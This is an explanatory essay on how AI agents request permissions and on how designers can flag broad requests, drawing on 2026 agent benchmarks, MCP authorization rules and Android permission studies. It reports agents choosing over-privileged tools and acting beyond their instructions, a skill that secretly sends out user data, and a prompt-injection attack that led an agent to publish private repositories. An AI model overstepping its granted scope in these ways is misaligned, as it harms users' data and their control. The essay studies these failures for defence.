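# Making broad permission requests by AI agents conspicuous rather than forbidden

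## Three ways to treat a broad request

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. The model picks each step, such as reading a file, sending a message or running a command, and ordinary program code executes it. Each of these operations is a tool call. Language models are known to leak private information and to follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a text. Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that a model with tools can do so with direct access to files and networks.

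Many agents therefore ask for permission before making certain tool calls. A permission prompt is the dialog in which a person, the approver, allows or denies the request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these prompts. Coding agents ask to run commands, change files and reach outside resources. They ask in the middle of the job because they choose their actions as the task unfolds.

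The scope of a request is the set of operations and resources it covers. Approval turns the request into a grant, the permission the agent then holds. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) separates the grant, which is a decision, from the credential, which lets the agent use it. One kind of credential is an access token, a string of characters that works much like a password.

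A permission request is broad when its scope clearly exceeds what the current task needs. Whoever designs the agent or the service behind it can forbid such a request, show it in the same kind of dialog as every other request (uniform prompting), or allow it only if it is explicit and looks different from ordinary requests (conspicuous treatment).

### Least privilege and the GitHub token

The case against broad requests dates to 1975, when the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The pair's main reason was to limit damage, since a faulty program can harm only what it can reach. The principle also shortens investigations, because auditors looking into a misused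 privilege need to examine only the few programs that held it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which the principle applies to agents: which tools the agent can see; whether the current step needs the tool the agent picked; which object, recipient, or amount goes into the call; how much of the output returns to the model; and how much authority a helper agent inherits.

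Parkinson and colleagues give an example that fails most of these criteria. A user connects a coding agent to GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories, and asks it to summarise one repository's open issues (bug reports and requests). The job needs two read-only tools, but the user has logged the agent in with a "classic" personal access token that has the "repo" scope. This gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access.

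The token grants more operations and more resources than the task needs, and the two excesses multiply. In a scenario from Parkinson and colleagues, the user can reach 50 repositories. If we treat each of the 40 tools as acting on one repository at a time, the token covers 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two.

GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines the "repo" scope as read and write access to code, collaborators, deployment statuses and webhooks (automatic messages to other services), plus management of an organisation's projects and team memberships. It lists no scope for reading a private repository's issues without being able to change them. A user with a classic token therefore has to grant all of this access even if the agent only needs to summarise a private repository's issues. A broad request is weak evidence that an agent is faulty or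 compromised, because sometimes the platform offers nothing narrower.

The token also affects which tools the agent sees. Agents reach GitHub through the GitHub MCP Server, a connector that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for finding and calling tools. Since January, the connector has checked a classic token's scopes at startup and hidden the tools those scopes do not permit (GitHub, 2026). If the token has the "repo" scope, the agent still sees the tools for writing, even when its job only involves reading.

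Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. GitHub also issues "fine-grained" tokens, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories and operations. A token limited to reading the repository at issue would have prevented the attack.

### Ban, prompt or mark

Banning broad requests follows directly from least privilege. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, an organisation's owners can block classic tokens from its resources, so that any attempt to use one there returns an error. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design. When someone assigns a task, software works out the permitted set from the agent's role, the organisation's policy and the text of the task.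 Because it never issues any other permissions, nobody can misuse them, and the protection should hold however capable or evasive the agent becomes. Enterprises settled for broad roles because no one could reset an employee's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text that a machine can process. The argument for a ban is strong, but it depends on getting the permitted set right before the work starts.

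Uniform prompting leaves the decision to the approver. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found frequent prompts in four of them. The Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. An approver in such a system can refuse the "repo" token but gets no help in distinguishing that request from routine ones. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of the prompts they saw.

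Under conspicuous treatment, the agent may still ask for the "repo" token, and the approver may still grant it. But the prompt must list the extra access it would grant (writing as well as reading, and all the other repositories as well as this one), and it must look different from the dialog for reading a single file.

Allowing a dangerous power but attaching a check to its use is an old idea. The Unix command sudo, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) offers as a model for agents, lets an ordinary user take on higher privileges only for a specific task. Saltzer and Schroeder, who worried that administrators at the top of a hierarchy could give themselves access to anything below, found closer examples in institutions outside computing. A bank manager may authorise a withdrawal when the customer has lost the passbook, but only after advertising the loss in a newspaper.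 A manager may open an employee's locked cabinet, but must get the key from a security office that keeps a logbook.

The equivalent inside a computer was the "prescript", a rule that takes effect whenever somebody tries to change who has access. It might record the person's name, delay the change for a day, or delay it until a second person attempts the same change. The aim was that "some independent judgment moderates otherwise unfettered use of authority".

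Permission prompts fit the "independent" part of the analogy less well, because the person who approves an agent's request is often the person who wants the task finished. GitHub comes closer to the original idea, though its arrangement applies to fine-grained tokens. An organisation can require its own approval for these tokens. The user may enter a justification, and the token can read only public resources until an administrator has reviewed it.

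### What a ban costs

After the agent has summarised the issues, the user asks it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. The next task may be in another repository. Parkinson and colleagues use this sequence to show that a token limited to exactly what one task needs blocks the next. Needs can also change within a task. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that agents' tasks may run for a long time across several systems and require further privileges as new information turns up. Permissions calculated at the start can't account for needs discovered later.

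Advocates of least privilege for agents mostly accept this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a scope that adjusts as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for any increase. Under the draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software starts with the scopes it needs and requests more step by step. Small steps keep each grant narrow but multiply the prompts, and Parkinson and colleagues expect users who face repeated prompts to approve broad increases simply to make progress. A strict limit that the agent can ask the user to raise can therefore still lead to broad requests.

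Some legitimate work cannot be done with narrow permissions. GitHub's fine-grained tokens cannot be used to contribute to a public repository the user doesn't belong to, cover several organisations at once, or access the site's package store. The first limit would affect a volunteer who wants an agent to send corrections to someone else's open-source project. GitHub says it is working to remove these limits, so a ban on broad requests should block less of this work over time.

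Another problem is that people want different things, which better tokens will not change. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that stops passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule would block a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it would still let airlines receive the details of a traveller who never wants them shared. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends that evaluators count wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks a mechanism prevents. It also notes that software can misread a task's boundaries, and that a manipulated prompt may lead the software to compute broader permissions than the user intended.

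Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than "absolute rules". A violation was a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should then check whether the trouble was unimportant or already dealt with. Making a broad request conspicuous leaves that check to the approver at the moment of the request.

### Four conditions

The protection then depends on a person, which security researchers have long regarded as a risk. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor advised designers to keep people out of security-critical steps where possible, and otherwise to look systematically for the points where people fail. Salerno and colleagues conclude from earlier research on warnings and automation that showing a prompt does not ensure that anyone understands the request.

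Call a broad request bad if an approver who knew all the relevant facts would refuse it. For conspicuous treatment to stop such a request, four things have to happen in order. The system must mark the request as broad (M). The approver must notice the mark (N), understand what the grant would allow (U), and refuse (R). The chance that all four happen is

P(stop) = P(M) × P(N | M) × P(U | M, N) × P(R | M, N, U)

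where the vertical bar means "given that". P(N | M), for instance, is the chance that the approver notices the mark given that there is one.

Some invented round numbers show how the product behaves. Let the system mark 90% of bad requests, let approvers notice 70% of the marks, understand 70% of the requests whose marks they notice, and refuse 80% of those they understand:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.35

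Out of 100 bad requests, the system marks 90. Approvers notice the mark on 63, understand about 44 and refuse about 35. The other 65 or so go through, although no single step has an alarming failure rate. Even if approvers noticed every mark, they would refuse only about 50. To stop 90 with four equally reliable steps, each step would have to work about 97% of the time.

Each factor in the formula takes the earlier ones as given, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. For the same reason, we cannot fill it in by multiplying percentages from unrelated experiments. A study of how many people notice a warning is little help in estimating how many of those people understand it. The factors also affect one another. A system that marks requests more freely will catch more of the bad ones, but people may stop noticing its marks as they become common.

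Refusal should be treated as a separate step in the chain. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), many actions outside the users' original requests went ahead because the users approved them when the agent asked. Some approvers, however, refuse a bad request out of general caution, without noticing that it was marked. They would also refuse it under uniform prompting, so the benefit of conspicuous treatment is the number of additional bad requests it stops.

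A ban at the point of request needs only the first link, the system recognising that a request is broad. With the same invented figure, it would stop 90 of every 100 bad requests, along with every legitimate broad request the system recognised. A ban that works by never issuing the credential is effective even when the system fails to recognise a request as broad.

The formula also covers only the moment of decision, but a grant may last long after the task. GitHub permits tokens with no expiry date and automatically removes only those unused for a year, so a "repo" token that the agent uses every week can stay valid indefinitely. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, could not withdraw its access to a folder from within the app, and that old sessions still had the access when reopened. Parkinson and colleagues propose authority that carries a price and expires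 on its own. Without a limit of this kind, a user who approves the "repo" token for one summary also exposes it to any malicious instruction that the agent reads in a later task.

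## How agents come to ask for too much, and how a system can tell

An agent may choose broad access even when a platform offers narrow access. For example, an agent might have one tool for reading a calendar and another for searching a whole workspace, including email and files. Either tool can answer a question about tomorrow's meetings. An agent that picks the workspace search makes an over-privileged selection, which means it uses a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do.

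If the system asks permission before each tool call, the approver sees a broad request whenever an agent chooses a tool with more privileges than its task needs. Benchmarks published in 2026 measure how often agents make such choices when nobody stops them.

### Reaching for the more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task, five turns and six simulated tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. Any of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs a powerful one. Calls to the ordinary tools can fail with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The benchmark counts a selection as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

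Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Even the models with low rates chose powerful tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

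*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of tool errors by running its scenarios with and without them. When every call worked, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios. When the first call to each ordinary tool failed, the model turned to a powerful one too early in 56.6%. So a broad request that follows an error is poor evidence that the task needs broad access, because the agent may have given up on an ordinary tool that would have worked on a second try.

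The models chose some kinds of excess privilege more often than others. The large model Qwen3.5-397B chose an over-privileged tool in 42.4% of the scenarios where the powerful tools used administrator rights, and in 45.7% of those where they skipped a validation or approval step. The rate was 13.1% where the powerful tools affected more people or systems than the task required. Yang and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose tools that remove obstacles.

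Ordinary safety training did little about this. One method cut the small model Ministral-8B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but cut its rate of over-privileged selection only from 68.8% to 62.5%. After the same training, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models to choose less powerful tools worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%.

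The wording of the user's request matters too. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by asking them to choose a skill for each request from a library of overlapping ones. A skill is a package of written instructions that explains how an agent should do a certain kind of job and what its limits are. The models failed in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when the request made the necessary authority plain, but in 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording hinted at a wider scope than the job needed. In most of the latter failures, they chose a skill that was too powerful.

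Li and colleagues then assigned the right skill and asked the models to choose tools for it. The broader tools were often easier to use because the agent did not have to name a folder or file. In cases built around that convenience, failure rates ranged from 75.0% to 97.8%. Rates were nearly as high for requests close to a skill's stated limit, even though the models were given the skill's full text. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice and that software outside the model has to enforce them.

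The FORTIS rates for tool choice probably overstate the danger. The scoring treats any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even a harmless one, and counts empty answers as failures. Both benchmarks also include a tempting alternative in every case, so neither measures how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed that 6,590 of them, just under 10%, took actions beyond the user's task. One skill's stated purpose was to record and chart work sessions, but it also contained instructions for the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them out. Here the excess came from whoever wrote the skill, and an agent with good judgement about tools could still have passed the excessive request on to the approver.

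### Acting without asking

An agent can also overstep by doing something the user never requested. A user might ask which emails to delete and find that the agent has already deleted some. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases of this kind and expands them into 286 tasks. For each task, the researchers listed in advance the actions that would exceed the user's instruction. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

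The agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained a planted malicious instruction (17.6%).

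The agents could ask a simulated user questions, and in 31.8% of runs they did so before finishing the task. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, effort and subject area, but it does not prove that asking prevents overreach, because whatever leads an agent to ask may also make it more careful. The simulated user also refused every proposal that exceeded the instruction, while real approvers are more lenient.

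In most runs the agent did not ask for permission, so there was no request for a dialog to make conspicuous. A system therefore needs software beneath the agent that intercepts a tool call and turns it into a request, even if the agent doesn't ask. Zhang and colleagues left out such controls to see what the agents would do without them.

### When the agent can see the breadth

A label that marks a tool as powerful could influence the agent before any approver sees a request. Parkinson and colleagues tested this on all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios with eight models, under five conditions:

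- No signal: the agent saw the ordinary tool descriptions.
- Instruction: the agent was also told to use the least powerful sufficient tool and, after a failure, to retry at the same level first.
- Privilege label: each tool description ended with a note such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". The note gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10.
- Label and instruction together.
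- Neutral label: a note in the same format gave the tool's typical response time. This checked whether extra text of any kind would change the agent's choices.

In one scenario, the agent's task was to change an employee's manager. The three ordinary tools went through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, and were labeled with costs of 3 or 4. One of the powerful tools wrote directly to the database and was labeled with a cost of 8. The agent could ignore the labels.

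The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones, as measured by Parkinson and colleagues.

| Model | No signal | Neutral label | Privilege label | Instruction | Label and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 64.7 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 42.5 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
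| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 30.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 12.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The privilege label produced its largest fall, 19.3 percentage points, on Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no room to improve. The neutral label did not help any model and made two of them significantly worse, so the fall came from the information about privilege.

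However, much of the improvement was only a delay. On Qwen3.5-397B, early use of powerful tools fell by 19.3 points, but their use after all three ordinary tools had failed rose by 15.1 points. In a scenario about publishing an article, the model with no signal tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With the label, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then switched to the same powerful tool. With the label and the instruction, it repeated its first call, which then worked.

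The share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without any powerful tool followed the same pattern. It was 18.8% with no signal, 21.5% with the label, 39.5% with the instruction and 51.1% with both. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with both. With the label, Llama-3.1-8B completed 45.2% of tasks instead of 82.0%, because after an error it often called tools that did not exist.

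Every ordinary tool in this benchmark worked when the agent called it again. But an approver could easily misread a delayed request for broad access, because "I tried the three narrower tools and they failed" would be true and would sound like a good reason to grant it.

The labels were also better than real ones are likely to be, since their costs separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones in every scenario. On two small models, most of the effect remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, so labels can be useful without being exact. But a model that follows a partly wrong label can also follow a dishonest one, so Parkinson and colleagues want labels to come from a source that the agent's input cannot alter.

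*Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar warning that Google introduced for Android developers in August 2017. Software found between 150 and 200 apps with similar functions for each app it checked. If fewer than 1% of those apps (3% from September 2018) used a permission that the checked app requested, Google privately notified the developer, adding that users prefer apps with fewer permissions and that unnecessary requests could affect the app's visibility in the store.

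By February 2019, 59% of the 19,215 apps that received a warning had dropped at least one permission. That figure overstates the warning's effect. Developers removed only 20% of the permissions Google had warned them about, and they also dropped others it had not. In a comparison group of about 12,000 apps with equally unusual permissions, whose developers did not get the report containing the warning, 45% dropped a permission. Even the difference of 14 percentage points may not all be due to the warning, because Google did not assign apps to the groups at random.

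The response also depended on the permission. Developers warned about reading a phone's list of accounts removed that permission in 65% of cases, compared with 7% for the camera. Peddinti and colleagues accept that some developers were right to keep a permission that few similar apps used. Like the models, developers asked for somewhat less when they could see they were asking for a lot, but many broad requests remained.

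### Recognising a broad request

To mark the remaining requests, a system has to compare what a grant would cover with what the task needs. Wu and colleagues give a definition that does this for actions. In simplified form, for an action *a* and a user's request *p*:

over-privileged(*a*, *p*) = sensitive(*a*) and [not authorised(*a*, *p*) or unnecessary(*a*, *p*)]

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is unnecessary if the agent can leave it out and still achieve what the user wanted. Suppose a skill analyses a code repository and sends the report to an outside address. Sending the report is legitimate if the user asked for it to go there but over-privileged if the user only wanted a local summary, so no fixed label on the tool can distinguish the two cases.

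Wu and colleagues apply the definition by generating tasks for a skill, removing the suspicious action and running the skill again. Of 8,328 skills that looked suspicious when their actions were compared with their stated purpose, this test confirmed 6,590. The test works well before anyone installs a skill, but during a live task the system cannot know how the task would have ended without the action, so it has to rely on cruder signs.

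The simplest sign is the tool's class, such as read, write or administer, but people do not always agree on which class a tool belongs to. An independent rater checked 150 of the tools that Parkinson and colleagues had labelled and chose the same class for 82%, with most of the disagreement over whether a tool was "write" or "administer". The classes also miss differences that matter to an approver, since checking the weather and reading someone's bank transactions both count as "read".

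Ting Yan's classifier, from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, adds two dimensions, the sensitivity of the data (such as health, financial or location records) and whether the action affects other people, money or the physical world. These are still a designer's terms, so Yan turned them into four categories that a user can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

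The classifier is a language model that reads a tool's name, description and input format. Three people labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 to refine the classifier's instructions and tested it on the other 100. It gave exactly the same action labels as the people for 69% of the unseen tools, and got the main action right for 90% when missing or extra secondary labels were ignored. Agreement was 77.8% on the sensitivity of data and 86.9% on effects beyond the user.

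Yan also tried a mapping based only on read, write and administer scopes. It got the main action right for 75.8% of the 120 tools, but the full set of labels right for only 16.7%, compared with 72.5% for the language model. A permission prompt based only on these three scopes would often get the main action right but leave out a consequence that the approver cared about.

The next test simulated a user who forbids a whole category of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category and stopped 4% of those that did not. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of forbidden tools let through to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The gain was small because only three of the 120 tools fell below the classifier's confidence threshold. The classifier also gave inconsistent action labels to five of ten difficult tools when Yan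 ran it ten times on each.

If few tools belong to a category, even a fairly accurate classifier with a 4% false alarm rate will produce many misleading marks. Suppose that the user has forbidden deletion and 50 out of 1,000 tools can delete something. At the measured rates, the classifier would stop 43 of the 50, but also 38 of the other 950, so nearly half of the 81 tools it stopped would be stopped by mistake. The figure of 50 is invented, and everyday tools may be easier to classify than Yan's.

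A more basic limit of consequence categories is that they describe what a tool can do, not what the task needs. A user who asks an agent to delete old drafts will still see a "deletes something" mark. An agent can also exceed its instructions without causing any of the listed consequences. Zhang and colleagues found that 36.6% of the overstepping they observed occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. Other harm appears only when an agent combines several calls that are harmless on their own.

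Google's comparison with similar apps avoids some of these difficulties because the software can flag a permission that almost no similar app requests without analyzing what the permission does. A version for agents would need records of what other agents requested for similar tasks. It would also miss unnecessary permissions that had become normal, as Google's did when most similar apps requested them.

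All of these methods depend on honest descriptions. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's supplier attach hints about the tool's effects, but Yan notes that no central authority checks whether names and descriptions are accurate. Yan did not test deliberately misleading names or descriptions, and concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### Why "allow python" is a broad rule

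A command normally begins with the name of a program, so it seems natural to write permission rules for coding agents by naming programs. The rule "allow ls" lets the agent run a program that lists the files in a folder. "Allow python" is much broader, even though it also names one program, because Python runs whatever code the agent gives it.

Python, however, is a programming language, and the command runs whatever code the agent supplies. That code can read, change or delete any file that the user's account can reach. It can also send data over the internet and start other programs, including ones the user has blocked by name. Unless something else restricts the code, the rule allows almost everything the user could do on the computer. The same is true of command shells and many build tools, because they also run the instructions they are given.

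A permission rule that names a particular script doesn't reliably limit what a coding agent can run. The agent can usually edit files, and if it can edit the script, it can put any code there and run it under the same rule. Reading the code before each run helps only partly, since a program can download more code once it has started. A dependable limit has to come from the environment the program runs in, for example one with access to a single folder and no network connection.

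Labels on tools do not solve the problem. The label from Yan's classifier is based only on a tool's general description, not the details of each call, so a tool that runs commands gets the same label whether the command lists a folder or deletes it. A system that relied on the label would have to flag every command or none.

The breadth of a lasting permission rule is easier to judge than the breadth of a single call. A request to run "python --version", which only prints the version number, is narrow. If the dialog also offers to allow all Python commands from now on, the request is broad, even though the command shown is harmless. A system can recognise this without predicting what the agent will do next, by keeping a list of programs that run arbitrary code and marking any lasting rule that names one of them.

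### Asking for scopes one step at a time

When an agent connects to an online service, the service helps determine how much access the agent requests. Under the current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), dated 28 July, a protected server rejects any request the agent's software sends without a valid token, and the rejection can list the scopes that the request requires. The software must treat those scopes as authoritative for that request.

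If the refusal doesn't specify any scopes, the software requests every scope on the server's published list of supported scopes. Under the Model Context Protocol, this list is meant to contain only the scopes that basic use requires. If a server lists its full range instead, the software's first request will be broad, even though neither the model nor the user chose that.

The protocol's security advice is meant to prevent this. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* quotes its recommendation that servers begin with a minimal set of scopes "containing only low-risk discovery/read operations" and avoid returning "the full catalog" when they refuse a request. When the agent later attempts something its token does not cover, the server names the missing scope and the software requests it.

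This procedure could make an agent lose access it already had. Suppose an agent that can read files tries to change one, and the server's response lists only the missing scope. If the software requests only that scope, the new token may allow writing but not reading. The next attempt to read then fails, the software requests reading alone, and writing stops working. WunderGraph, which makes software for connecting services, ran into an endless loop of this sort. According to a guide by the login-software company Descope (2025), since updated, the July revision has the software request the old and new scopes together.

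The fix makes a conspicuous prompt harder to design. Each new request now repeats everything the user approved before, so the list grows as the work goes on. If the dialog shows the complete list, the user can miss the one new scope among the familiar ones. The prompt needs to separate the access the agent already has from the access it would gain.

Step-by-step requests also don't cover every agent. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and connectors that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the agent are supposed to take their credentials from the local environment. If the user has stored a GitHub token with the "repo" scope there, the agent starts with all of that token's access, with no instruction from a server to begin with less.

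The procedure also doesn't cover how an agent uses a scope it already holds. WorkOS, another login-software company, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, when connecting the server, so the call goes through. The protocol has no standard way for the server to require a person's confirmation before the deletion, which leaves the agent's own software to stop the call and ask.

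## What people do with ordinary permission prompts

To judge whether making broad requests conspicuous helps, we need to know how often approvers stop a bad request when every request looks alike. Most of the older evidence comes from Android phones. Google first showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app, and later had apps ask when they first needed the data. Coding agents may even ask before running a single command.

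### Android's lists at installation

In early versions of Android, a person installing an app saw a page listing everything the app could access. The person could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Google did not review apps at the time, so the list was supposed to alert users to apps that requested too much access.

Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), checked whether it did. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. They met the second group in a coffee shop, introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention their interest in security. They asked each person to find and install a coupon app and, once the person had passed the permissions page, asked what had been on it.

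In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, four of the 24 people who had installed apps before (17%) looked at the permissions. Ten others did not look but knew that the page listed permissions, and the remaining ten didn't know. Two of those ten thought the page contained legal terms. Three people said they used to read the permissions but had stopped.

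Few people understood what they were accepting. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, but 53% of answers included at least one correct choice.

In many of the mistakes, people thought a permission allowed more than it did. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Of the 83 people asked about it, 30 said that it let an app place calls and 27 said that it let an app charge purchases to a credit card. Felt and colleagues think that such overestimates discourage reading, because someone who believes that every app gets dangerous powers has little reason to read the next list. A prompt that overstates a request could discourage reading in the same way.

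People also had trouble noticing which permissions were missing from a list. The researchers asked each of the 25 participants whether a certain app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To know that an app can't send messages, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending them and see that it is missing. One participant who had done some Android development got the question wrong because he did not know whether such a permission existed.

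The coffee-shop study measured attention, understanding and refusal in the same people, so it shows how many did all three. Five of the 25 paid at least occasional attention to permissions and could correctly explain 70% or more of those they were shown. Two of these five, or 8% of the sample, had also cancelled an installation because of permissions at least once. With so few people, the true share could be much higher or lower.

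Three other participants could also describe installations they had cancelled because of permissions. Of the five people who had cancelled an installation for this reason, one could not explain any permission correctly and another explained two out of seven. People can refuse a request without understanding it, so a refusal rate is a poor measure of comprehension.

Felt and colleagues hoped that the minority who paid attention to permissions might protect everyone else by writing reviews, and six of the 25 had learned about an app's permissions from user reviews or the press. There is less opportunity for this with agents, because thousands of people see the same permission list for a popular app, whereas an agent's request usually comes up in one person's session, for one task, and nobody else has examined it.

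### Which requests people would have blocked

An installation list also doesn't show when or why an app will use a permission. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded every use of a protected resource, 27 million in all, and occasionally took a screenshot when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as reading text messages or the phone's location. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had been doing at that moment and said whether they would have prevented it.

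The 36 participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed, and 30 of them would have blocked at least one. For just over half of the requests they wanted to block, they thought the access was unrelated to the app's purpose. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. For about a third of those requests, they considered the data private, whether or not the app needed it.

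People would have blocked 43% of requests from apps they could not tell were running, compared with 29% of those from visible apps. When the phone was in use, the researchers predicted decisions better from the app, its visibility and the individual user than when they also included the type of permission. A mark that depends only on the type of data or tool would therefore leave out much of what people care about. People also differed greatly, and their scores on two standard privacy questionnaires did not predict what they would block.

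Asking users for permission every time was unworkable. Even if phones had asked only when an app obtained sensitive data, each would have shown 5,111 prompts a day, or one every 17 seconds around the clock.

The 35% measures what people later wished they could have blocked. Nobody had to give up a working feature to block anything, and some may have misjudged what an app needed. Refusing a real request can mean losing a feature, and people do it less often.

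### Asking at the moment of use

Android 6.0 dropped the permission list for most apps. An app now asks for access to one thing at a time, such as the location or the microphone, usually when it first needs that access. The user can refuse and still keep the app.

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks on their own phones. Participants denied 16% of requests, and 49% of them denied at least one. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) found almost the same denial rate, 16.7%, across 36,152 decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, each followed for 30 days. Average denial rates ranged from 12.0% in the United States to 25.0% in Argentina, excluding Hong Kong, where the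 sample was small.

Both studies probably undercount cautious behaviour. Participants had to install an app that monitored their phone, which very private people would avoid. Some apps also show their own screen first, with a "Not now" button, and never send the official request if the user presses it. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals that their main count had left out.

The reasons people gave for denying permissions suggest that many were thinking about what the app needed. In Bonné and colleagues' study, where people could give several reasons, the most common were that the app shouldn't need the permission (41% of denials), that it would probably work without it (40%) and that the user could always grant it later (40%). In 13% of denials, people just wanted the screen to go away, so some refusals, like some approvals, are automatic.

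People were more likely to refuse requests that surprised them. Cao and colleagues asked participants, right after a decision, whether they had expected the request. Participants had denied 12.2% of expected requests and 26.9% of unexpected ones, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for country, type of permission and other factors. Conspicuous treatment aims to make an approver stop and wonder about a broad request, but on phones surprise usually didn't lead to refusal, and people still granted nearly three-quarters of unexpected requests.

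People denied requests less often when the app gave a reason (7.1%, compared with 15.4% without one). Cao and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were good or true, and they cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 apps in which a significant share of the stated purposes were wrong. An AI agent can produce a fluent reason for any request, including a request it makes because of a planted instruction.

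Replacing the list of permissions at installation with a question on first use brought the phone's behaviour closer to what people wanted. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. The participants' phones occasionally asked whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. The researchers then worked out what each permission system would have decided in the same cases. Asking on first use would have matched the person's answer 84% of the time, compared with 25% for asking at installation.

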